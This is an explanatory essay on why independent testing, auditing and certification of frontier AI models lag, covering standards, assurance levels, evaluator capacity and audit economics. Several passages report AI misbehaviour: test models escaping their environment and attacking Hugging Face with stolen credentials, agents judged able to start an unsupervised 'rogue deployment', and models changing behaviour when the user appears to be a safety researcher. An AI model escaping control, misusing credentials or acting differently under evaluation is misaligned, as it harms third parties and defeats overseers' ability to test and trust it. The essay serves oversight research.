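# Why independent testing and certification of AI models lags without legal requirements

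## What do testing, auditing and certifying an AI model involve?

In independent testing of an AI model, people outside the control of the company that built it examine the model or the company. Few organisations can do this for the most capable models. A common explanation is that prospective assessors put off hiring specialists and building test facilities until a law guarantees them clients, while lawmakers hesitate to require audits that almost nobody can yet perform. Fortune (2026) published a version of this argument in August, which held that research organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, along with cybersecurity firms and the big audit firms, already have much of the expertise, and that the missing piece is "a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation".

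A rival explanation is that testing lags because the science is immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes assessing AI systems as an open technical problem, because tests often fail to measure what their designers want to know. If that is the main obstacle, a law would create demand for a service that nobody knows how to deliver well. Choosing between the two explanations requires a fairly exact definition of the service.

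### One claim, three kinds of check

Take a developer that claims its model refuses dangerous biology requests.

An evaluation is one or more tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, to test whether a model refuses dangerous biology requests, an evaluator sends it a set of them and counts the refusals. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so the evaluator also sends harmless biology questions and counts how many the model wrongly refuses. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, runs a public tracker of biology refusals. Its *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* explains that the knowledge that helps a graduate student rescue a failed experiment can also help someone misuse biology.

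Test results also go out of date quickly. SecureBio found that scores on its tracker change from day to day, which it takes as evidence that developers keep adjusting their models' safeguards. Some of the adjustments are large. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update on 7 August to the system that hands biology questions over to a less capable model. In the company's own tests, the update cut those handovers by about 85%, mostly to spare people with innocent questions. A refusal score from July therefore doesn't reflect Fable 5's safeguards after the update.

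Test results also depend on which version of the model the evaluator gets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the production version, which has every safeguard in place, from a version with minimal safeguards. Tests on the production version show whether the model refuses an ordinary user's request. To learn how much the model could help someone who got past the refusal, the evaluator needs the version with minimal safeguards, which only the developer can supply. Most outside evaluators today can only send queries and read the replies.

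An audit is a check by an assessor of whether a developer's systems, practices or claims meet stated criteria. ISO/IEC 17000, the International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary for this field (ISO, 2020), notes that an auditor needs defined requirements before starting, to know what information to collect. An auditor of the refusal claim might begin with the developer's published safety policy. The auditor might then check whether the company tested the version it released, whether the safeguards work in every product through which customers reach the model, which employees or favoured customers can use a version without them, and whether the company left out any bad results.

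Auditors can't answer any of these questions by sending prompts to the model, so Brundage and colleagues want them to examine the whole organisation. They call treating one component as if it stood for the whole an "abstraction error". For example, a model could refuse every request in the test set, but if security is poor, a thief could copy its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and train the copy to stop refusing.

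Assurance is the general name for evaluations, audits and certification that give others grounds for trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of it. Near the bottom, the auditor relies heavily on what the company chooses to share. At the top, the auditor could rule out significant deception, which for the refusal claim would mean being confident that the company was not hiding a second, unguarded model. They place the best current practice at the first level and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Although they want auditing to grow fast, they judge the upper two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, which concedes much to the view that science is the constraint.

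Certification is a formal statement by an assessor that a product, system or organisation meets a standard. For the running example, a certifier could state that, on a given date, this version of the model, with this configuration of safeguards, refused at least 99% of the requests in a named test set and wrongly refused no more than 2% of the harmless ones, as a named standard requires. (The figures are invented.) The certifier could not state that the model is safe, or that it will refuse a disguised request that someone devises next month. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry that reproduces the ISO wording, cautions that such a statement does not by itself provide "contractual or other legal guarantees". Because safeguards change quickly, Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding carry explicit conditions and lapse automatically once those no longer hold.

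### The chain behind a certificate

To be credible, that invented certificate, like any other, would need a standard, a test method, a competent assessor, an accreditor that vouches for the assessor, and someone who acts on the result.

No standard defines what a model must do to satisfy a claim such as "refuses dangerous biology requests". The assessor or the developer sets the criteria, so a buyer cannot compare one assessor's pass with another's. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) treats technical standards as the foundation of any quality assurance system and reports that those for AI are still developing. As a result, according to the roadmap, neither AI systems nor their assessors have clear requirements to meet.

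A standard needs a test method before anyone can check whether a model meets it. If a standard sets a refusal rate of 99%, for example, someone still has to decide which requests count and whether testers type them plainly or spend a week disguising them. Two careful evaluators who decide differently will report different rates for the same model. Methods also have to keep up with the models. MCNAIR, reviewing Anthropic's finding on the chemical and biological risks of Claude Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic already treats the model as able to give significant help to people with a basic technical background who want to make known weapons. The remaining question was therefore whether the model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed them up. The newest automated test for this that MCNAIR knew of was an RNA design task from May 2026, and the reviewers urged Anthropic to develop new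 tests with outside parties. A poor method can be worse than none. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

Testing also requires an assessor who can apply the method and interpret the results. In the refusal example, this means a team that understands machine learning and can tell a dangerous answer from a textbook one. UK assurance firms told the government that they struggle to find people with the full range of skills, which includes law and governance as well as engineering. The firms train auditors in-house because relevant courses are expensive and few are of practical use to an auditor. Even skilled assessors can do little without information from the companies they assess, and the same firms often cannot get it. Some companies fear for their trade secrets, while others do not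 know what an assessor needs.

A buyer cannot judge any of this and so needs an accreditor. Accreditation is formal recognition by a higher body that an assessor is competent and impartial. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, grants it. Without an accreditor, a lenient assessor can issue a certificate that looks just like a strict assessor's, probably at a lower price. Something close to this already exists among certifications for competence in AI assurance. The UK government found such certifications on offer, could not easily establish their quality, and noted that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them.

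The last link is a person or institution whose decision depends on the certificate, such as a hospital that will not buy a model without one, an insurer that uses it to set premiums, or a regulator that can keep an uncertified product off the market. Without such a decision-maker, the developer has little reason to pay for any audit, let alone a demanding one. Fortune describes insurers as stuck because they lack a trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risk, which the earlier links would have to provide.

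Certification depends on standards, test methods, laboratories and accreditation schemes, and the people who insist on seeing a certificate mostly end up paying for these. A mandate, meaning a legal requirement to be tested, audited or certified, creates such people immediately. European product law follows this pattern, combining harmonised standards with notified bodies, which member states designate to assess certain products before sale. But a mandate directly provides only the final step. Parliament can oblige a developer to buy an audit, but that doesn't give auditors a way to measure whether a model would help an expert build a weapon, though it may well make more people look for one.

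### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

One AI certificate is already on the market, and most of the certification chain behind it is in place. It is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023 that sets requirements for an AI management system (ISO, 2023). An AI management system is an organisation's policies, objectives and processes for handling AI, not a piece of software. To qualify, an organisation needs an AI policy backed by its leadership, assigned responsibilities, a procedure for assessing and treating risks, assessments of how its AI systems affect people, internal audits, and a way of correcting faults. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply, whatever its size.

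The organisation also sets its own AI objectives. ISO prescribes a management system for pursuing them but deliberately avoids detailed guidance on how to run processes such as risk management. For the developer with the refusal claim, a 42001 auditor would look for evidence that the company assesses the risks of its models, that someone is responsible for the biology risk if the company has identified it, and that a failed test leads to a correction. The standard sets no minimum refusal rate and the certificate would not report one, so certification does not show that the model is safe.

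The scope can also be narrow. According to the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the certified "organisation" may be a single department of a larger one, and a new firm may qualify before it is fully operating if it has policies and procedures in place and can produce evidence of them. A typical holder might be a company like Dynascale, a technology group in Douglas that sells AI and workforce management tools to hotels, shops and shipping companies. Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026) reports that Dynascale passed a combined audit for 42001 and the information-security standard ISO 27001 with no faults. That result describes the company rather than its AI tools, but a customer can reasonably take some comfort from it, since a company with a procedure for noticing failed safeguards is a better bet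 than one without.

Certifiers know that customers readily confuse certification of a management system with certification of a product. Bureau Veritas's rules for clients with older management-system certificates, such as ISO 9001 for quality management, warn that the mark "covers your management system, not your products". Clients who show the mark beside a product on a web page may have to add a statement making this clear.

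ISO (2025) issued ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for the certifiers themselves, in July 2025, 19 months after the standard they audit against. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rulebook for bodies that certify management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, ties its specific criteria for auditors' competence to the newness of this market. The ISO (2025) text also covers conflicts of interest, follow-up checks, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. Nearly half of its 31 pages concern how much time an audit should take. Audit time matters because certifiers compete for clients, and the easiest way to undercut a rival is to spend fewer days on site. ISO/IEC 42006 strengthens the assessor and gives the accreditor something to check, but it adds no test of any model.

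Certifying a model would require a product certification scheme, which falls under different rules. Under ISO/IEC 17067 (ISO, 2013), such a scheme must set out its scope, the standards it refers to, the tests or inspections involved, and criteria for the certifying bodies. Some schemes certify a single batch of goods, and others follow continuing production with repeated checks. Neither type suits a model well. A batch certificate would be accurate for the configuration tested but might be obsolete within a week. A continuing scheme would need almost constant testing, and the AIQI Consortium knows of no widely adopted standard for keeping a model's performance consistent through retraining. The UK government left certification of AI products out of its roadmap.

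### Inside, outside and government assessors

People agree that developers should test their own models, but disagree about who else should and what makes a tester an outsider. ISO calls a check that a company performs on its own product a first-party check, even if a consultant performs it on the company's behalf and under its control. A third party must be independent of the provider and have no interest in the product as a user. Independence here means freedom from the provider's control or authority, and the definition doesn't cover who pays. Assessment under the auditee-pays model, in which the company being assessed chooses and pays its assessor, can therefore count as third-party assessment, although ISO separately defines impartiality as freedom from bias or conflicts of interest.

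Much of what developers call external testing is close to the line between internal and external. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes outside work that re-examines a safety conclusion by a different method from outside work that gives the developer extra expertise or extra staff during a busy period of testing. If a developer hires biologists to write test questions to its specification and for its own use, their work is internal by ISO's definition, even if it is excellent.

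Published reports on new models mix all of these. One Anthropic report has separate sections on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs, which together fill about four of its well over a hundred pages. Coverage can also differ by risk. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it reported that the results of METR's outside tests agreed with its own low estimate of the risk from automated AI research. A reader can't infer from that agreement whether the model refuses dangerous biology requests.

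Government assessors don't fit neatly into the ISO scheme, which gives regulators as an example of a second party because they act for the people who use a product. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that this work found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This is good evidence that outside assessment can improve a model even without certification. However, the two bodies have usually gained access through individually negotiated agreements. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of assessments that draw on non-public information, and whether anyone can read the results.

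## How much independent testing capacity exists today?

For the most capable models, very little. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that the organisations dedicated to testing frontier AI for safety probably had only a few hundred full-time employees between them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported over 100 technical staff. The private evaluators are much smaller: METR had somewhere between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research 15 to 20. These figures are rough, but several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research or similar organisations, so they should know. (They also want the field to grow, which gives them some reason to stress how small it is.)

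### Who tests frontier models, and on what terms

Most evaluators specialise. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit, mainly studies whether people could lose control of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Apollo Research looks for deception, and SecureBio covers biology. Transluce, a non-profit lab, favours examining a model's internal workings as well as its answers. FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs test whether people can get around safeguards. In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards. All eight are in the United States or the United Kingdom.

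Almost all of this work concerns models rather than the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture, and of no case in which an outside body had tested a Chinese model before its release.

Philanthropy and payments from developers fund most evaluators. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it accepts free access to models and free tokens, the units of text by which developers bill customers. Of the nine evaluations METR lists between March 2023 and early April 2025, it did seven in partnership with the developer and two, both of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, without the company's involvement. An evaluator who works without the developer has to wait until the model is released and has no access to information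 the company keeps private.

Evaluators who want more than that must negotiate for it, as the government institutes do, and Brundage and colleagues found that these contracts are almost always confidential. Evaluators seldom see a model more than a few weeks before launch, and sometimes have only days to test it. Some developers don't name their testers. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside assessment without saying who did it, which makes it hard for others to judge the work or hire the same people.

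### The larger assurance market

The wider market for AI assurance employs far more than a few hundred people. The UK government counted 524 firms in the British market in 2024, employing about 12,500 people, or roughly 24 each. It put their gross value added, which is what they produce minus what they buy in to produce it, at £1.01 billion, so their revenue would be higher. The government thinks gross value added could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if the obstacles to wider use of AI are removed.

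These numbers depend heavily on who counts as an assurance firm. The government's first analysis of the market, in November 2024, also estimated that there were 161 UK-based assurance firms. The government's definition of assurance includes work that companies do on their own systems. The government describes third-party firms as a relatively small part of the market but doesn't say how small.

Most of the services on sale have little to do with frontier models. The government's examples are bias audits, risk assessments and performance tests. BSI, the British standards body, checks customers' algorithms and datasets, using an ISO technical standard to measure bias. A bank that wants to know whether its lending software treats applicants fairly may find this useful. But someone who does that work well can't necessarily tell whether a model would help an expert build a weapon, and would rarely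 have access to a version without safeguards.

The larger market for conventional security auditing could still help. It is mature, and some leading developers already pay for such audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that big professional services firms could work with specialist evaluators as subcontractors, which would give the specialists an organisation able to run a large audit. But this wouldn't produce many more people who know how to check whether a developer's model weights are safe from theft, and outside assessment of that is far less developed than assessment of ordinary corporate security.

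### What an auditor can conclude at each level

How much capacity the world needs depends on how much certainty people want from an audit. Brundage and colleagues try to spell this out with four proposed AI Assurance Levels. The costs below are their own loose estimates, and the dates for levels 3 and 4 assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
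|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off; a limited set of internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| 2: moderate assurance | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training and test logs; records of safety decisions; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
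| 3: high assurance | Several years | All models and training data; all relevant staff; continuous records of how the company uses its computing | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high assurance | Continuous | As at level 3, plus tamper-evident records from the hardware and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At level 1, an auditor might report finding no evidence, after three weeks of testing, that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This level of review is useful because it would catch a dangerous ability that shows up under standard tests, or a glaring gap between a company's policy and its paperwork. But the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it, and could easily miss an ability that only a skilled tester can draw out, or a second model that nobody mentioned. In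 some other fields, this wouldn't count as an audit under professional standards.

Even so, few assessments had reached level 1 by January 2026. Brundage and colleagues believed that one of them was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its own models would sabotage its work. METR saw an unredacted version, so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. The deepest access that Brundage and colleagues knew of in any assessment consisted of tests through the developer's interface, a few private documents, one staff interview, partial access to the models' written reasoning, versions of models trained to comply with any request, and the company's assurances on certain points.

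At Level 2, the auditor starts to check the company's account instead of relying on it. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, reads the records of a release decision, asks staff whether those records match what happened, and confirms that the model under examination is the one customers use. These checks should expose sloppiness and selective reporting of good results. The auditor still has to assume that the samples are typical and that nobody is actively lying.

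Brundage and colleagues thought level 2 would be possible by the middle of 2026, given agreement on methods and investment in ways to protect trade secrets. There is still no agreement on methods. In September, Krywko reported in Scientific American (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*) that no standard yet existed for what a rigorous audit involves.

Access has improved faster, at least for METR. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR also received private information about how the companies use these models. According to its *Progress Report*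 (2026), METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human knowing. An outside body could hardly have reached that conclusion by testing public products. However, the assessment window was only a month, and one evaluator's pilot with four willing companies is not a service that others can buy.

Reaching levels 3 and 4 would take more than extra staff and goodwill. At level 3, the auditor might state that the company had carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. At level 4, the auditor should be able to make a similar statement even if a company with plenty of money and talent were trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues have in mind the kind of confidence that the United States and China would need before relying on each other's promises.

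The main difficulty is that an auditor can examine everything the company hands over and still not know what it held back. An employee can quickly switch off a safety feature, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. To rule out a hidden model, the auditor would need a reliable account of how all the company's chips had been used, and the techniques for producing such an account aren't ready.

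Confidentiality makes this harder, because the records that would reassure an auditor are often the ones a company most wants to protect. Cryptography may eventually help. For example, a zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. But these proofs still take too much computing to use at scale, and an alternative that runs tests inside sealed hardware has so far worked only on small models that aren't in commercial use. The auditor would also have to keep checking, because a company could start using a hidden model after an audit found none.

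Levels 3 and 4 are not yet achievable because the science is immature. The methods for levels 1 and 2 are also far from settled, but people can already do useful work with them, and the shortage of staff and access is the bigger constraint.

### Finding the staff

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs to mirror the development team role for role, because nobody can audit a job that no one on the team has done. This may be too strict, since a good investigator can often find a fault in work they couldn't have done themselves. But an audit team needs at least someone who understands how developers train these models, and most people with that knowledge work for developers, which can pay them far more than a non-profit can.

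Many of those people also own shares in the companies they would be auditing. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding all shareholders could leave too few qualified auditors. They would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit, but let other team members disclose theirs instead. They also suggest training academic researchers, including graduate students, who have many of the technical skills and could use the income. This seems the most promising way to add auditors quickly, though researchers would need a formal training programme, and probably some form of accreditation, before others could trust their audits.

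### Six days at OpenAI

The largest published outside investigation of an AI incident shows the other shortages in practice. In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing hacked their way out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI published a 37-page account of the incident on 26 August. METR and a second research organisation, Redwood Research, published their own 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

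Three people worked on site at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days there, but after they raised questions about the data, it invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI set the dates they could examine. The agreed scope was seven questions and excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat.

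The investigators took no fee, but they used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run its models, as much as Brundage and colleagues expect an entire level 1 audit to cost. That figure is the price a customer would pay, so OpenAI's own cost was presumably lower, but METR would struggle to find such a sum often. OpenAI also had to lift its usual limits on how fast a customer can send requests. Otherwise the analysis would have taken far longer, however much the investigators could spend.

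Developers' gifts of this kind can be large. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. An unnamed developer had also supplied those credits for free. METR found no evidence that the attackers had reached sensitive information, but a developer deciding how much to show outsiders will notice that small organisations have security problems too.

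The investigators needed so much computing because they had far more material than three people could read. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which Wijk and colleagues describe as often unreliable. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong pointed to an example in its footnotes. An agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent-looking description. The AI agent that summarised the episode for the investigators didn't make clear that this was malicious, and a second agent asked to check the summary suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. For such work the investigators mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself played a minor part in the incident. They saw no sign of deliberate distortion, but an audit can't be much more trustworthy than the AI it relies on when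 there is too much evidence for people to read.

The investigators also couldn't run the internal model most involved in the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. They could read what the model had done but couldn't test what it would do in a slightly different situation.

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information beyond a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators say it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where the text notes it. METR also depends on good relations with developers, and its staff knew that embarrassing OpenAI might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. Wijk and colleagues say this affected judgement calls about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims.

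OpenAI gave the investigators more data when they complained, and they published unflattering findings. A LessWrong reader therefore went too far in arguing that nobody should call such a report independent because OpenAI could end the arrangement at any time. But the reader is right that each future investigation depends on an invitation.

### Access to people

Documents and transcripts need explaining. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, and he thinks auditors mostly need access to people. An engineer can say in five minutes which of two contradictory logs is correct, or mention that everybody ignores a certain rule.

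Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a generous version of this in September. Outside evaluators would work inside frontier companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish. Anthropic could remove proprietary or security-sensitive material, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

Chiodo and Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, both see a danger that evaluators who work inside a company and socialise with its staff will find it harder to criticise them. The danger is real, but for now it seems a better problem to have than the existing one, which is that an evaluator who has interviewed only one member of staff is unlikely to learn how the company makes its decisions.

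### Models that recognise the tester

Even with more access, testers would still have to work out how to test models. Brundage and colleagues list familiar weaknesses in testing: questions can leak into a model's training data, test conditions can differ from real use, and success in breaking safeguards depends on the tester's skill. A model may also behave worse than anything a tester finds.

*User awareness in frontier models*, an August 2026 Transluce paper by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, investigated whether a model's behaviour depends on who the user appears to be. The researchers used 280 user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary Americans. They ran Anthropic's Claude models on the same tasks for every identity in Claude Code, a programming tool that shows the model the user's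 email address. They also added a folder and a short memory file with the user's name and job.

The model was given four kinds of task: predicting what it would do in an ethical dilemma, estimating its chance of solving a hard problem, grading an assistant's answer, and responding to borderline harmful requests. For each identity, the researchers measured how far the average result differed from the average for ordinary Americans.

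Claude was slightly more cautious with famous AI people. Its confidence that it would act as it had predicted fell by 1.4 percentage points, its estimate of its chance of solving a hard problem by 1.5 points, and its grades by 0.11 on a ten-point scale. It also stopped to reason more often, by 4 points on the ethical dilemmas and 10 on the borderline requests. Invented employees of the same organisations produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so the employer alone seems to account for part of the effect.

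These averages are small, but some differences between people are large. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence about its own behaviour fell by 5 points and the share of trials in which it reasoned rose by 25 points. It was also 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they appeared to come from her, and 14 points more likely when they appeared to come from the linguist Emily Bender.

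This is partly reassuring for the refusal test described earlier. Claude refused famous people in AI outright about as often as it refused anyone else, so the refusal rate might hardly change. A score for how much useful help the model gave would change more, because Askell received substantive help 8.1 percentage points more often than an ordinary user, and Bender 13 points less often.

Other models besides Claude show the effect. Zhong and colleagues repeated two of the tasks on 24 models from six families, comparing Askell with ordinary users. In 22 of them, the model was less confident about its own behaviour when the user seemed to be Askell, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. No model shifted significantly in the opposite direction. The people who cause the largest shifts may differ between models. In a full run on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the AI safety writer Eliezer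 Yudkowsky produced the largest overall shift, and Askell ranked 45th.

An auditor could catch this in some older models by reading their reasoning. GLM-4.6 mentioned who the user was in 64% of its reasoning traces, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, although their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote the study, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve this problem.

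Nothing in the study suggests that models are plotting against their auditors, and its authors say that the behaviour isn't obviously harmful in the cases they tried. But safety researchers produced most of the largest shifts, and they are also the people most likely to carry out an audit. In Claude's case one of the two largest belonged to Ryan Greenblatt, who was among the three investigators at OpenAI. (That can't have affected the transcripts he read there, since the agents had finished their work weeks before he arrived.)

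Testing under an invented name avoids the immediate problem, but it shows only how the model responds to somebody it has no information about. Chiodo prefers to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt points out that this can't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors will probably need to do both, so the same small number of people will have more tests to run.

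### Results that go stale

Those people also have to repeat tests because developers keep changing their models, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology safeguards. Often evaluators don't know something has changed. Brundage and colleagues report that companies sometimes update a model in the middle of an evaluation, or switch to a weaker or compressed version without notice when their servers are busy. Outsiders have limited ways to detect this. Some researchers are developing "fingerprints" that would reveal a change in a model from its answers, but there has been little work on detecting other changes, such as a new filter or new hidden instructions.

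Most outside evaluations cover a single point in time, and nobody updates them. Keeping them current would take automatic monitoring of the parts that change daily, new tests after each major release, and periodic reviews of the company itself. The monitoring should get cheaper once someone has built it, but the tests and reviews are skilled work that evaluators must repeat for every developer.

Brundage and colleagues think outside organisations couldn't meet the demand if every frontier developer asked for an audit at the highest levels. They think broad coverage is probably achievable at the lower levels if evaluators draw on academics and the large professional firms. No general rule requires that coverage, so evaluators choose projects partly by how dangerous a model seems and how much they expect to learn.

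## Why has voluntary demand not built more capacity?

Developers can buy outside testing that no law requires. A frontier developer could easily afford a basic audit, yet such audits were still rare at the start of 2026. Economists have a fairly standard explanation for markets like this, though some parts of it fit AI much better than others.

### Who can recognise a good audit?

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof published *The Market for "Lemons"*, a paper about used cars. A car's owner knows whether it is a lemon, or bad car, but a buyer doesn't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse, buyers lower their offers, and more owners withdraw. In the extreme case, only lemons are sold.

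Something similar can happen to audits. Suppose, using invented figures, that a thorough audit costs $500,000 and a cursory one $100,000. If customers knew an audit was thorough, a good result would bring the developer $800,000 in extra profit. If they knew it was cursory, it would bring in $150,000. But customers see only a certificate. If they guess that half of all audits are thorough, any certificate is worth $475,000 to the developer, which doesn't cover the cost of a thorough audit. Developers therefore buy cursory audits, customers realize this, and the value of every certificate falls to $150,000.

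The audit market is worse than Akerlof's used-car market in one respect. Used-car buyers want a good car, but a developer that buys an audit to impress its customers gains nothing from scrutiny they can't recognise. Even if a thorough audit cost only $300,000, the developer would do better with a cheaper, cursory one, because both certificates would bring in the same sales.

People in the industry describe the problem similarly. For *Going pro?*, a joint study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in or near AI assurance. One auditor complained that a company could meet some of the criteria in ISO/IEC 42001 "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". Another interviewee thought that some auditors' certifications imply real ability while others "just look nice", and that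 it is hard to tell which are which.

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance. In an opinion piece about the White House's AI accord, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the auditors. Schellman may benefit from scrutiny of lower-quality competitors, but the question is still reasonable.

Buyers who can't easily judge the quality of an audit usually rely on the auditor's reputation. An auditor whose clients have stayed out of trouble for thirty years can charge more than a newcomer. But no AI auditor has a record that long, and for the gravest risks even a long record would prove little. Because such events are rare, an auditor who reports that a model won't help anyone build a biological weapon will be right in almost every year, whether or not the testing was good.

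Outsiders who can't assess an evaluator's work may judge its people instead. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. It is fair to ask about an evaluator's affiliations, but they are a poor guide to whether it ran the tests properly.

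### Why silence doesn't look bad

In 1981 two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, separately worked out that if companies can prove how good their products are, we should expect them to do so even when no law requires it. Imagine ten developers whose safety scores run from 1 to 10. If nobody publishes a score, customers assume the average, 5.5, so the developer with a 10 gains by publishing. The remaining nine average 5, so the developer with a 9 publishes too, and this continues until only the developer with a 1 has nothing to gain. Customers can then infer that a developer that doesn't publish has the lowest score.

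For AI, most of the conditions behind this result fail. The first is that proof must be cheap. Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that proving a score costs a company as much as 30 points are worth to it. A company with a score of *t* gets *t* − 30 if it publishes. If every company below *t* stays silent, customers assume that a silent company has the average score for that group, so staying silent gets it *t*/2. The two are equal when *t* is 60. Every company below 60 therefore stays silent, and customers credit each of them with 30 points instead of assuming the worst. If proof costs more than 50 points, no company publishes.

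The auditor's fee probably matters less to an AI developer than the risk of giving outsiders access to its weights, training methods and internal documents. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) treat AI risk as a market failure and disclosure as part of the remedy, but they acknowledge a trade-off between disclosure and intellectual property.

Customers also have to be able to trust what a company publishes. In the example with ten developers, a company with a 4 can't claim a 9. In practice an AI developer can choose the test, the version of the model and usually the tester. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still rest entirely on developers' own evaluations or on assessors that the developers picked. ("Entirely" goes a little too far, since METR has tested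 DeepSeek's models without the company's involvement.)

Customers will take a company's silence about a test as a sign of a bad result only if they believe the company has run the test. For many risks, it may not have. Customers can't distinguish a company that has never tested whether its model can deceive an auditor from one that ran the test and disliked the result, which gives developers some reason not to test.

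Voluntary demand also depends on customers caring about safety testing. A business choosing a coding assistant wants to know how well it writes code, and is unlikely to pay more because the model also refuses to help with nerve agents. Google DeepMind often doesn't name its outside testers, which would be harder to continue if customers objected. Some developers barely need customers. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence Inc., which doesn't prioritize releasing products.

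The conditions do sometimes hold. One person told Groves and colleagues that their multinational consulting firm had asked a company it worked with to get certified. The process was very intensive, but afterwards the company could also do business with many of the consulting firm's peers. A powerful buyer wanted the certificate, other buyers valued it too, and the supplier needed the work. Frontier developers rarely face a buyer with that much power.

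### Most of the benefit goes to other people

Suppose an audit costs $1 million and would, on average, save the developer $300,000 in lawsuits and lost business and save everyone else $5 million in harm. The audit is worth doing overall, but the developer has no financial reason to pay for it. Economists call the $5 million an externality. Fixing any problems the audit found would cost the developer more and could delay a release while its competitors went ahead.

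When one developer has its models independently tested, its competitors also benefit. Brundage and colleagues point out that an incident at one careless company can reflect badly on the whole industry. The first developer to commission a new kind of test also pays for mistakes that later clients avoid, so each developer has some reason to let another go first.

People disagree about whether demand is strong or weak partly because the governments and members of the public who want outside assessments mostly wouldn't be the ones paying for them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes growing demand for these assessments but no suitable way to fund them. Philanthropists have covered part of the cost, but auditors can't count on them.

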